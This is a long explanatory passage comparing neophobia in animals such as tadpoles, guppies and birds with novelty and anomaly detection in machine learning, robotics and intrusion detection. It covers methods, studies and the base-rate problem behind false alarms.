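| Wood frog | Diving beetle larvae | Ambush | Higher |
| Wood frog | Crayfish | Pursuit | Lower |
| Wood frog | Rainbow trout | Pursuit | Lower |
| Wood frog | Fishing spider | Ambush | Higher |
| Wood frog | Adult diving beetle | Ambush and pursuit | No difference |

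The team thought of this explanation for the adult beetles only after seeing the result, and beetles that chased more did not catch their tadpoles any faster in the survival trials. But the pattern holds in every row of the table, plausibly because frightened tadpoles move less. Keeping still helps against a predator that waits for prey to swim past, but it makes a tadpole an easier target for one that searches for prey. An attack by any predator could have produced the alarm cue, yet the tadpole responds with a particular defense, which may be the wrong one.

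If the predator is a trout, a tadpole suffers more harm when it keeps still (*H₁*) than when it doesn't (*H₀*). Keeping still is then a mistake even if it has no other downside and the tadpole is certain that it is in danger. By contrast, in Brilot and colleagues' baseline case, a bird that chose the wrong escape was no worse off than if it had done nothing, apart from the effort.

Even so, keeping still can improve tadpoles' chances of survival on average. In the Alberta ponds, beetle larvae that hunt by ambush far outnumber the other predators, and none of the usual predators seems to hunt only by pursuit. Suppose that keeping still saves one tadpole in five from an ambusher but loses an extra one in five to a pursuer. It is then worthwhile as long as tadpoles meet more ambushers than pursuers. If somebody stocked a pond with trout, keeping still could do more harm than good, and the tadpoles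 could not detect the change from the alarm cues.

Ecologists distinguish three levels of naivety in prey that face a new predator, and two of them help explain these results. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control*, a paper on the return of pine martens in Europe, describes these two as failing to recognize the predator and recognizing it but failing to respond appropriately. Neophobia can make up for a failure to recognize the predator, but it does not correct an inappropriate response, and the trout and crayfish results suggest that it can make the consequences of that response worse.

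All the tadpole experiments described here measured survival against one kind of predator at a time. In the 2018 study, the tadpole was also shut in a container about 20 centimeters across with a predator that hadn't eaten for two days. A field experiment with damselfish came closer to natural conditions. Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues (2015), in *Background level of risk and the survival of predator-naive prey*, compared young fish from high-risk and low-risk backgrounds, only some of which had learned to recognize predators. Among fish with no specific knowledge of their predators, those that had spent four days in high-risk conditions survived longer on a natural reef. Four days is probably too short for much change in body shape, so these fish most likely survived longer because they behaved differently. This is good evidence that general fear can improve survival against the mixture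 of predators on a real reef, though results might differ on a reef with a different mixture.

### What fear costs and how it fades

An animal that avoids new things can miss food, and while it is hiding it can't court a mate or defend a territory. Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023), in *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, offered food to wild guppies in 42 pools along two Trinidadian rivers with many predators. They lowered a white plastic box with fish flakes at the back into the water near a group of guppies and waited up to five minutes, usually at three places in each pool. In about 21 per cent of the pools, no guppy entered the box in any trial. Those fish missed a safe meal, but the experiment had no familiar box for comparison, so some of them may have stayed out because they weren't hungry.

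The team also timed how long guppies in the same pools took to inspect a brightly painted model of an unfamiliar fish. In pools where guppies were slow to inspect the model, they weren't reliably slow to enter the box. A single measure of neophobia may therefore be a poor guide to how much an animal loses through caution in other situations.

These losses may be temporary. Feyten and colleagues expect prey to lose their fear of a new cue if it proves harmless and to keep it if it proves dangerous. Szabo and Ringler describe a corresponding change in the brain. A new stimulus activates a large network of nerve cells, and this activity declines as the stimulus becomes familiar. A cautious animal then misses only a few meals while it gathers information, but it has to stay close enough to learn something. An animal that flees at once and never returns can't find out whether the cue is harmless,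 much like Meacham and Bergstrom's fox that stopped digging.

Dorfman and colleagues describe *extinction*, the process by which an animal stops responding to something it used to fear, as new learning that competes with the old memory without erasing it. This would explain how fear can return after it seems to have disappeared. The guppies' fear also came back, after one further dose, but they had lost it during a quiet week and not through repeated contact with a harmless odor.

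Companions can slow the recovery. In the doctoral thesis *Social Learning of Predation Risk and Safety* (2017), Crane paired fearful minnows with calm ones that knew a certain odor was safe. One meeting with one calm minnow did little to reassure the fearful fish, and the calm fish became fearful instead. Groups of calm minnows, or several calm minnows one after another, did reduce the fear. Birds can also make each other more cautious. In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025), birds tested together waited longer to approach food than birds tested alone, according to the news report *Why some birds fear new things while others adapt easily*. If every bird in a flock waits for another to go first, none learns that the food is safe.

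### Is it novelty that frightens animals?

Biologists disagree about what triggers neophobia. Greenberg and Mettke-Hofmann (2001) define it as avoiding something "solely because it has never been experienced" and is unlike anything in the animal's past. Dorfman and colleagues argue that no stimulus is ever wholly new to an animal. People see a moth or a pair of faces in a random inkblot, and other animals, they suggest, also compare each new thing with what they already know. On this view, what looks like fear of novelty is partly inborn fear but mostly *fear generalization*, in which a bad experience with one thing makes an animal afraid of similar things. An animal poisoned by one food, for example, may avoid another that looks like it.

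They picture everything an animal might encounter as laid out on sand, with similar things close together. Raindrops leave round marks, each covering a group of things the animal fears. A newborn has a few large marks for its inborn fears, such as anything long that slithers. These marks shrink as the animal learns which of those things are harmless. Painful experiences add new marks, and worse experiences leave larger ones. The animal is afraid of a new thing if it falls inside a mark, and otherwise stays calm.

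The model separates four influences on neophobia: bad experiences, good experiences with things the animal feared, inborn fears, and the inborn tendency to learn and generalize fear. This helps researchers interpret differences between animals. Domesticated rats and birds are less neophobic than wild ones, even when researchers raise both in the same captive conditions. Because both groups have had similar, mostly harmless experiences, Dorfman and colleagues conclude that domesticated animals have fewer or weaker inborn fears.

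Much of the case that novelty has no effect of its own rests on what brains can do. In mammals, the hippocampus stores relationships between experiences in something like a map, and the amygdala links some of those experiences with fear. Even fruit flies can generalize. Researchers taught flies to avoid a pattern by pairing it with heat, then changed the background color. Normal flies still avoided the pattern, but flies without mushroom bodies, brain structures involved in learning, did not. This research shows that animals compare new things with old dangers, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of novelty.

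If novelty triggers fear, something that resembles nothing the animal has ever feared should be among the most frightening things it meets, whereas the raindrop model predicts that it should cause no fear.

Experiments on alarm cues partly support both sides. Crane, Feyten and colleagues cite studies in which prey learned to fear a predator's odor after smelling it once with an alarm cue. The fear spread to the odors of related species but not to new things in general, as Dorfman and colleagues would expect. In another study, fish called rainbow darters also feared an unrelated new odor after a single pairing, possibly because the alarm cue was stronger. That explanation fits the idea that worse experiences have larger lasting effects.

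The zebrafish are harder to explain in this way. Trout odor doesn't obviously resemble the smell of injured zebrafish, and an empty tank resembles it even less, yet the same treatment made fish afraid of both. Dorfman and colleagues could reply that repeated danger enlarged the marks to cover both. But if a mark can grow to cover almost everything unfamiliar, their account is hard to distinguish from the one they reject. Researchers could test the two accounts by giving frightened fish a range of new odors, some similar to the original danger's smell and some very different, along with a familiar harmless one.

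Dorfman and colleagues propose comparing how nocturnal prey react to a strange object under a full moon, when many of them are in more danger, and on a moonless night. If neophobia depends on what an animal has learned and inherited, the object should frighten it equally on both nights, provided it is equally motivated to approach. The object should be more frightening under the full moon if animals become more suspicious of novelty whenever they are in greater danger.

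How much protection neophobia can offer depends on whether an animal fears novelty itself or only generalizes from old dangers. Fear of novelty gives it some defense against any predator it can tell is unfamiliar. An animal that only generalizes would not be alarmed by a predator unlike anything it has learned or inherited a fear of, much as security software with very broad signatures would still miss an attack unlike any it has on record. This may be why the zebrafish from safe tanks ignored the smell of trout.

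## How is an unfamiliar input recognised, and what is missed?

A zebrafish can fear a new odor only if it can tell that the odor is new, and a machine also needs a way to detect new inputs. Forrest and colleagues could list the short patterns of system calls that a mail program normally makes and treat any other pattern as new. That method would count almost every picture as new, because a camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice. For images, robot sensors and text, engineers need a score that changes with important differences but not with trivial ones. There are several ways to compute one, and with any of them, something plainly new can score as normal.

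### Confidence and disagreement

The simplest novelty score uses an image classifier's own output. The classifier computes a number for each label it knows, then converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1. The novelty score is 1 minus the largest share, so a picture whose largest share is 0.97, for "cat", scores 0.03, and one whose largest share is 0.55 scores 0.45. This requires no extra training. Li and colleagues think the whole approach is mistaken, but even they accept that it does about as well as more elaborate methods on standard tests.

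An uncertainty score can flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs that each showed several known categories. The classifiers had high uncertainty about how to label them, although the photographs came from the same collection as the training pictures. When uncertainty was used to separate these photographs from pictures of unknown categories, the area under the ROC curve was only about 0.6. The classifiers were as confident as usual about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to no known category, and detection was no better than chance.

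An *ensemble* is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same job. It can help distinguish a hard choice between known labels from a lack of knowledge. Suppose four models examine a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog, and each gives "cat" 50 per cent. They then examine an airplane, and two of them give "cat" 95 per cent while the other two give it 5 per cent. The average is 50 per cent for both pictures, so the average can't tell them apart. But the models agree about the blurred photograph and contradict each other about the airplane. A common measure of this is

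disagreement = uncertainty of the averaged answer − average uncertainty of the separate answers

If an even choice between two labels counts as 1 bit of uncertainty, the blurred photograph scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the airplane scores 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

Disagreement between models reveals an unfamiliar input only if the models make different mistakes. If they have all learned that pointed shapes mean "cat", they may all confidently call an airplane a cat. More training data can also reduce disagreement. Li and colleagues found this when they trained the last layer of an image model to sort airplanes, dogs and trucks. Detection of other categories got worse as they added data.

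### Distance from known examples

Before a classifier assigns a label, it turns each input into a list of numbers called *features*. Pictures that the model treats alike get similar lists. A distance score measures how far a new input's features are from those of the training examples.

Suppose there are only two features, and training pictures of cats are centred on (2, 5) and dogs on (8, 5). Within each group, the standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. New pictures at (4, 5) and (2, 7) are both 2 units from the centre of the cats, but a difference of 2 is ordinary in the first feature and very unusual in the second. The score therefore divides each difference by the standard deviation before combining them.

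| New picture | Distance from cats | Distance from dogs | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 1 |
| (2, 7) | 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 4 |

The novelty score is the distance to the nearer group, so a threshold of 3 would raise an alarm only for the picture at (2, 7). This score is a simple case of the *Mahalanobis distance*, which also allows for features that tend to rise and fall together. If neither feature distinguishes airplanes from cats, a picture of an airplane could be at (2, 5) and score 0. Real models can have the same weakness, even with hundreds or thousands of features.

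### Copying a random network

*Random network distillation* starts with a neural network whose settings engineers choose at random and never change. This fixed network turns each input into a list of numbers. The engineers then train a second network to reproduce those lists, using only familiar inputs. The novelty score is the distance between the two networks' lists for the same input. It is small for familiar inputs because the second network has trained on similar ones. For unfamiliar inputs, the second network has to extrapolate, and it usually does so badly because the lists are arbitrary.

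Researchers first used this score for the opposite of caution, to make learning agents seek out places they hadn't explored. But a new input won't necessarily produce a large error, and a copying network that is too small will also make errors on familiar inputs.

### Likelihood under a model of the data

A *generative model* learns what familiar inputs are like as a whole, not just how to label them. Some can calculate a likelihood, *p(x)*, for any input. Li and colleagues cite three studies from 2018 and 2019 in which such models gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones, so treating low likelihood as a sign of novelty, though intuitive, can miss unfamiliar inputs.

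A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is tossed 100 times, the most likely single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. In practice nobody will ever see 100 heads, because vastly more sequences have about 60. A detector that flags low likelihoods would still rate 100 heads as the most normal result. Engineers can instead flag likelihoods that are unusually high or low, but Li and colleagues object that "unusual" has several possible definitions and that choosing between them can be arbitrary.

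They also argue that *p(x)* is the wrong quantity to use. By Bayes' rule, whether an input is unfamiliar depends on how likely it is among unfamiliar inputs compared with familiar ones, and a model of familiar data supplies only half of that comparison. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar readings follow bell curves of width 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A correct model of the familiar readings rates −2 and 2 as equally unlikely, and the area under the ROC curve is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, rates higher readings as less likely, and the area rises to 0.92. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real image features, where detection improved steadily as they made their model fit the familiar data less well.

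But the wrong model does better in the example only because the unfamiliar readings are on the right. If they were centred on −2, the wrong model's area would be 0.08, far worse than chance, while the correct model's would still be 0.86. An engineer who can't predict where the unfamiliar readings will be should therefore prefer the correct model. The example proves that a better model of normal data isn't always a better detector, but it doesn't show engineers how to build a better detector.

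### Watching a system as it acts

A robot receives a stream of observations, so a detector can judge several together. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a warning system for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. These robots can often cope with something new, so alarms based on novelty alone would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. FIPER raises an alarm only when recent observations have been unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions have also been uncertain.

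FIPER measures unfamiliarity by applying random network distillation to the features that the robot's controller extracts from its camera images. To measure uncertainty, it has the controller generate many possible plans for the next few moves and calculates their *entropy*, which is low if the plans form a few tight groups and high if they are scattered. FIPER uses entropy because plans can differ widely just because there are two good ways around an obstacle. The entropy is 1 bit if half the plans go left and half go right, and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight directions. FIPER adds up each score over a short period, so one odd image is unlikely to trigger an alarm.

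The team tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two with real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). To provoke failures, they changed things such as the size of the blocks or the chair's starting position. FIPER learned what was normal only from successful runs, using 50 of each simulated task and 10 of each real one.

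The table shows how often FIPER missed a failure or raised an alarm in a successful run, averaged over the five tasks. The team compared three kinds of threshold and also tried raising an alarm when either score was high.

| Threshold | Misses, both scores needed | False alarms, both scores needed | Misses, either score enough | False alarms, either score enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each moment | 9% | 35% | under 1% | 95% |
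| Changes over time, set from whole runs | 28% | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| Constant | 41% | 13% | 7% | 57% |

The main version of FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds, which are set separately for each moment of a run. It caught nine in ten failures, on average less than a third of the way through the time allowed, but it also raised an alarm in about a third of successful runs. A successful run could cross the thresholds at many different moments. The other two kinds of threshold use conformal prediction, which limits false alarms when conditions resemble those of the earlier successful runs, but they missed many more failures.

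FIPER's accuracy, the average of its hit rate and the rate at which it correctly raised no alarm, was 78 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the best of four other methods. Most of the advantage came from the real tasks. On the pretzel task, FIPER scored 85 per cent and the next best method 67, but other methods did slightly better at sorting and stacking blocks. For every method, the team chose the kind of threshold and the length of the scoring period that worked best on these same tasks, so all the methods would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

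A system that acts can also compare what happened with what it predicted. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve on this with an idea from physics. Their detector, ACTI, has a forward model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a backward model that infers the previous state from the result. Its raw score is the difference between the log-likelihoods the two models assign to what happened. The team reasoned that a normal but hard-to-predict event would be hard for both models, so the difficulty would cancel out. ACTI then measures how far the raw score is above or below its usual value at that moment, and averages the last 20 results.

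They tested ACTI and 14 other detectors in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, walking robots and a version of the game Breakout, with ten separately trained agents in each. They introduced a fault a third of the way through a run. The main results cover noisy sensors, sensors that dropped out, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator (the part that carries out the agent's commands).

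Novelty scores often drift during a normal run, so the team compared each score after a fault with the score at the same moment in a matching run without one. When the team instead compared late scores with early ones in fault-free runs, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI, appeared to detect something.

| Score | Area under the ROC curve | Average delay before an alarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|
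| Likelihood of the current state | 0.715 | 47.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the current state | 0.827 | 53.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement about the next state | 0.864 | 27.1 |
| Ensemble's error in predicting the next state | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 |

The delays depend on a threshold that about 5 per cent of normal steps exceed, so a normal run of 1,000 steps would have false alarms at about 50 of them.

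Checking predictions against events worked better here than examining each state alone. But the backward model did not measurably improve ACTI. A version with only the forward model had almost the same area under the curve, did slightly better on another measure of accuracy, and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. In a test at medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised the area under the curve by 0.040, about as much as ACTI's lead over the ensemble's prediction error. Some of the other detectors might therefore do nearly as well with the same averaging.

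### New in a way the score ignores

All these scores depend on a *representation*, the set of properties that the system records about an input. An input that is new only in a property the system doesn't record can still score as normal. In CoinRun, for instance, moving the coin changes only a small part of the picture, and a score based on features that don't depend on the coin's position would stay the same.

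Li and colleagues estimated how much information about novelty the features of image models contain. They used those features to train a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The classifier was given labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have, but it still made many errors on difficult sets of images. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the same features, though a more flexible classifier might have found differences that this one missed. Results improved only slowly as the image models got larger. On one difficult set, the largest model they tried, which was trained on images from across the internet, still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation.

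A detector may not be able to use the right information even when the features contain it. Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated familiar images from one unfamiliar set, which improved Mahalanobis detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one of their models, the combinations that helped detect one unfamiliar set made others harder to detect, so an engineer would need to know what the unfamiliar images were like before choosing which combinations to keep.

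A detector can work well with only a few features. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) describe a detector for learning agents that uses only two numbers for each sensor: its average over a recent period, and how similar its latest reading is to those just before. They report that it matched or beat far more complicated detectors, including one with 794 features per sensor, and needed about a six-hundredth of the computation. Many faults apparently affect such simple quantities. But the detector scores each sensor separately before averaging the results, so it would miss an abnormal combination of normal readings. For example, a heater running in a hot room suggests a broken thermostat, even though a hot room is normal in summer and a running heater is normal in winter.

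Likelihood also depends on how the data are represented. If a sensor's readings are spread evenly between 1 and 100, readings of 2 and 90 are equally likely. If an engineer records the logarithm of each reading instead, the likelihood (strictly, the probability density) at 90 becomes 45 times that at 2, although the sensor hasn't changed.

Engineers must also decide what to compare an input with. Hodge and colleagues separate what a model has learned from its *operational design domain*, the conditions for which engineers designed the whole system. In their example of a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be unfamiliar to the model because few training pictures included it. The model may also have failed to learn another sign because of how engineers set up the training. A detector that compares inputs with the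 training pictures might catch the Chinese sign and the rare European one, but it probably won't flag a sign that the model failed to learn despite seeing it in many pictures.

### Can a detector learn to recognize anything unfamiliar?

Engineers build most detectors from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when those examples can be enough. Roughly, it defines detection as *learnable* if some procedure gets ever closer to the best achievable detector as familiar examples accumulate, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar data are within a given range of possibilities. Theorists can prove such guarantees for ordinary classification without assumptions about the data, but Fang and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for detecting unfamiliar inputs unless some assumptions are made.

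Some unfamiliar inputs can be missed because they overlap with familiar ones, as when an intruder with a stolen password behaves exactly as its owner would. But detection can be impossible even without overlap. If someone has recorded normal temperatures of 18, 19, 21 and 22 degrees, a reading of 20 might be normal but not yet observed, or it might be a sign of a fault. More readings make the gaps smaller but never remove them all.

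Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. For images, detection is learnable if the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. If familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this offers little practical reassurance. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

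Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more hopeful result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by relaxing the definition so that the number of examples needed can depend on the data instead of being fixed in advance. It is still not enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. But if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one, the detector can raise an alarm for any input farther than that distance from all its examples. In the temperature example, if faults always differ from normal temperatures by more than 1.5 degrees, 20 can't be a fault because 19 is normal, but 30 raises an alarm. This detector never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate.

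Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data often have properties that help separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, particularly in the internal features of a well-trained network. But this separation can fail, as it did when Li and colleagues' model gave cats and dogs very similar features. An engineer also can't confirm the separation from familiar data alone. It seems reasonable to assume it for a robot that might encounter an unusual object by chance, but not for an attacker who can choose inputs close to normal.

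One possible remedy is to show the model some unfamiliar examples during training. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last category. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. In a separate test, they trained a model to be uncertain about a large set of other images, which improved detection in most cases but made the model more than 10 per cent less accurate on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

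Li and colleagues conclude that using such classifiers to detect novelty is a flawed approach, although they accept that training on many more categories generally helps. But a score can be a useful proxy for novelty without measuring it directly. Whether it is good enough depends on how often the unfamiliar inputs that matter also get high scores. Engineers have to test that for each use, because a good result on one set of unfamiliar images doesn't show that the score will work on another.

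### Large language models

Comparing an input with training data is especially difficult for large language models. Developers train them on enormous collections of text and, as Plaut notes, mostly don't publish the data. An outsider who writes a strange request can't check whether the training data contained thousands like it. Even a developer with full access would struggle, because almost any sentence resembles something in a collection that large. The input may still be new, because familiar sentences can combine to describe a situation that nobody has faced before.

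It is also unclear which training data an input should be compared with. Developers usually train a model to continue text from a huge collection, then use far fewer examples to train it to give helpful and safe answers. A request in a rare dialect might resemble plenty of text in the collection but nothing in the later examples.

Some scores don't require training data. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so anyone with access to those numbers can compute the model's confidence or the likelihood of a text. But the confidence score can be misleadingly low when a model is sure of an answer and divides its probability among many ways of wording it. Likelihood can also mislead, since a long random password is very unlikely text even if the training data contained many passwords, and a fraudulent letter in standard business English may be quite likely.

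Li and colleagues ran one language test, on BART, a small model by current standards. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right 96 per cent of the time on familiar material. They then gave it sentence pairs from two other collections, with the threshold set so that 95 per cent of familiar pairs passed as familiar. More than 95 per cent of the pairs from one collection also passed, as did more than 92 per cent from the other. The first collection poses the same task with different sentences, so some of those misses may be harmless. The test doesn't show how well such scores work on the largest current models.

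Engineers can avoid part of the problem by defining normal more narrowly. A company that uses a language model only to answer questions about train tickets could collect a few thousand ordinary questions and measure how far each new one is from those. A question far from the others would be new to the job, though the model might still handle it easily. FIPER also learns what is normal from successful runs, without access to the controller's original training data. Römer and colleagues therefore expect it to work with much larger robot models, but they haven't tested it on them.

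### Threats that look ordinary

Some problems barely change anything that a novelty score measures. In one of Mittag and colleagues' tests, a fault replaced each observation with one from a few steps earlier. The agent might normally receive any of these observations, but they arrived late, and ACTI's area under the curve was about 0.68 in two environments. ACTI's average of 0.958 excludes this fault because the team couldn't reliably control the fault's severity in the other four environments.

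Some attackers look ordinary on purpose. The security company Trend Micro describes malicious software called EvilAI that poses as productivity tools and is hard for users and security products to tell from legitimate programs. According to TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026), most attacks that use AI are still easy to notice, but some Chinese hackers now use slower and quieter ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that malicious actors continually look for ways around its safeguards.

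Other threats look ordinary without any disguise. An employee may steal files that he opens every day for his job. Small payments may each be harmless but add up to a ruinous sum. If a machine was already faulty when engineers recorded its normal behavior, their record includes the fault, and repairing the machine might set off the alarm.

Against threats like these, people need protection that doesn't depend on noticing anything strange. Signatures still work against recorded attacks, even those that look normal. Limits on what anyone may do also help, because they apply to both familiar and unfamiliar actions. For example, a daily limit on cash withdrawals reduces the loss from a stolen card even if the thief uses it exactly as the owner would.

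## Why are most alarms false when threats are rare?

A detector can catch every attack and still raise alarms that are nearly all false. When almost everything it examines is harmless, even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are threats to find. Overlooking this is the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson worked out its consequences for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the result with tests of real detectors.

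### Twenty records in a million

Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) every day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Intrusions would then affect only 20 of the million records, a base rate of 0.002 per cent.

Suppose 20 records in a million are real threats, and a detector flags all 20 but has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It also flags about 10,000 harmless records, so only about one alarm in 500 is real. If the false alarm rate falls to 1 in 100,000, there are about 10 false alarms, and about two thirds of the alarms are real.

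The general formula comes from counting alarms. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Out of *N* records, *Nb* are threats, and *Nbh* of those raise alarms. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are harmless, and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of those raise alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels *N*:

alarm precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The ratio of true to false alarms is therefore the base-rate odds multiplied by *h* / *f*. Doubling the hit rate improves this ratio as much as halving the false alarm rate. But the hit rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so raising it from 70 per cent can improve the ratio by a factor of only about 1.4. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 improves the ratio a thousandfold.

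| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the detector catches 70% of threat records | Precision if it catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.14% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 58% | 67% |

A higher hit rate is still worth having, because it means fewer misses. It just does little to make the alarms more believable.

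The bottom row requires a very good detector. In the standard model with two bell curves, catching 70 per cent of threats at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a *d′* of about 4.8. A detector with a *d′* of 3 can keep misses and false alarms to 7 per cent each, but with false alarms held to 1 in 100,000 it would catch only about 10 per cent of threats.

Nobody reads audit records one at a time, so Axelsson also grouped them into events of ten records each. This leaves 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000 events, the security officer gets about one false alarm a day. If it is 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms for two real ones, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarm at that rate.

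He had no measurements to support his figure of two intrusions a day, and he called his probabilities subjective. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number. With twenty intrusions a day, if a detector caught 70 per cent of them at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about seven out of eight alarms would still be false.

### Twenty years of detectors

In the tests Axelsson could find, every anomaly detector had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high for his example. One signature-based system came close to his target, as did two methods that learned from sequences of system calls, much as Forrest and colleagues had done.

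Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, reviewed later research, mostly from around 2017. Detectors that didn't rely on signatures still typically had false alarm rates of about 1 in 100, and rarely as low as 1 in 1,000. He estimated that the best detectors had improved about tenfold since Axelsson's paper, while the volume of data had grown far more.

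Erbacher describes a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets (small units of data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37 per cent of them would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 alarms an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. This overstates the work, because one download may contain thousands of packets and software can group them into a single alarm. Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when counted by session. But grouping would have to cut the number of alarms about nine-thousandfold before four analysts could check them all.

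Erbacher also objects that many researchers report their results as *accuracy*, the share of all inputs that a detector labels correctly. On Axelsson's network, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.998 per cent accurate. Test data can also contain far more attacks than a real network does. In one set that Erbacher mentions, 40 per cent of the examples are attacks. A detector that catches 70 per cent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 would have an alarm precision of 98 per cent on such data, but 0.14 per cent on Axelsson's network.

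### The closed world

If test data contains an unrealistic share of attacks, an engineer can correct for this by putting the true base rate into the formula. Test data with too little harmless variety is harder to correct for, because it makes the measured false alarm rate wrong. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made this criticism in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on why organizations hardly used learned anomaly detectors despite years of promising research.

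They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its examples than at finding things that are different. An online shop can recommend books by comparing customers' purchases, and a bad recommendation does little harm. An anomaly detector has only normal activity to learn from, which is enough in a *closed world*, where the examples cover everything normal. Real networks aren't closed, because the mix of programs and the amount of traffic can change greatly within hours, and faulty software sends garbled messages that look like attacks.

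When Sommer and Paxson wrote, the best-known public test data came from simulated traffic more than ten years old. In tests from the same program, Axelsson had noticed that hit rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks the detectors' designers hadn't seen, but false alarms didn't increase. He suspected that the testers had varied the attacks without varying the harmless traffic, so the tests would not have revealed a detector whose definition of normal traffic was too narrow.

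Sommer and Paxson's other main objection was that detecting an anomaly doesn't explain it. They called the distance between "this is unusual" and "this is an attack" the *semantic gap*. An alarm might show that a computer sent ten times its usual amount of data at three in the morning. The operator needs to know whether someone was stealing files or running a backup, and the answer may depend on an arrangement between two colleagues that isn't in any traffic record. Sommer and Paxson didn't reject machine learning, but they advised developers to target narrow, well-defined kinds of attack and to find out what their detectors actually respond to.

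*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 people from seven *security operations centers*, the teams that monitor an organization's systems and respond to alarms. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from *benign triggers*, where the detector had correctly found what it was designed to find but the organization had a good reason for it. For example, a company may keep an insecure version of Java because an old program needs it. The staff attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers. A more accurate detector would still report the insecure Java unless it also had information about why the company kept it.

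### What security teams receive

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, obtained 115 million network alerts covering four years at an American supercomputing center. The center's security team of nine faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. About 49 per cent were benign triggers, and at least 27 per cent came from failed attacks.

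Alarm precision depends on what counts as a threat. It is 0.01 per cent if only successful attacks count, and more than 27 per cent if failed ones do too. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how useful an alert is, because failed attempts on a network open to the whole internet are so common that an analyst can do little with each one.

Even 0.01 per cent overstates the number of attacks, because a single attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021, an intruder got into one server through a badly configured database and used it to attack other computers, which set off more than 1,000 alerts. A system can also produce many alarms and still miss attacks. The network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

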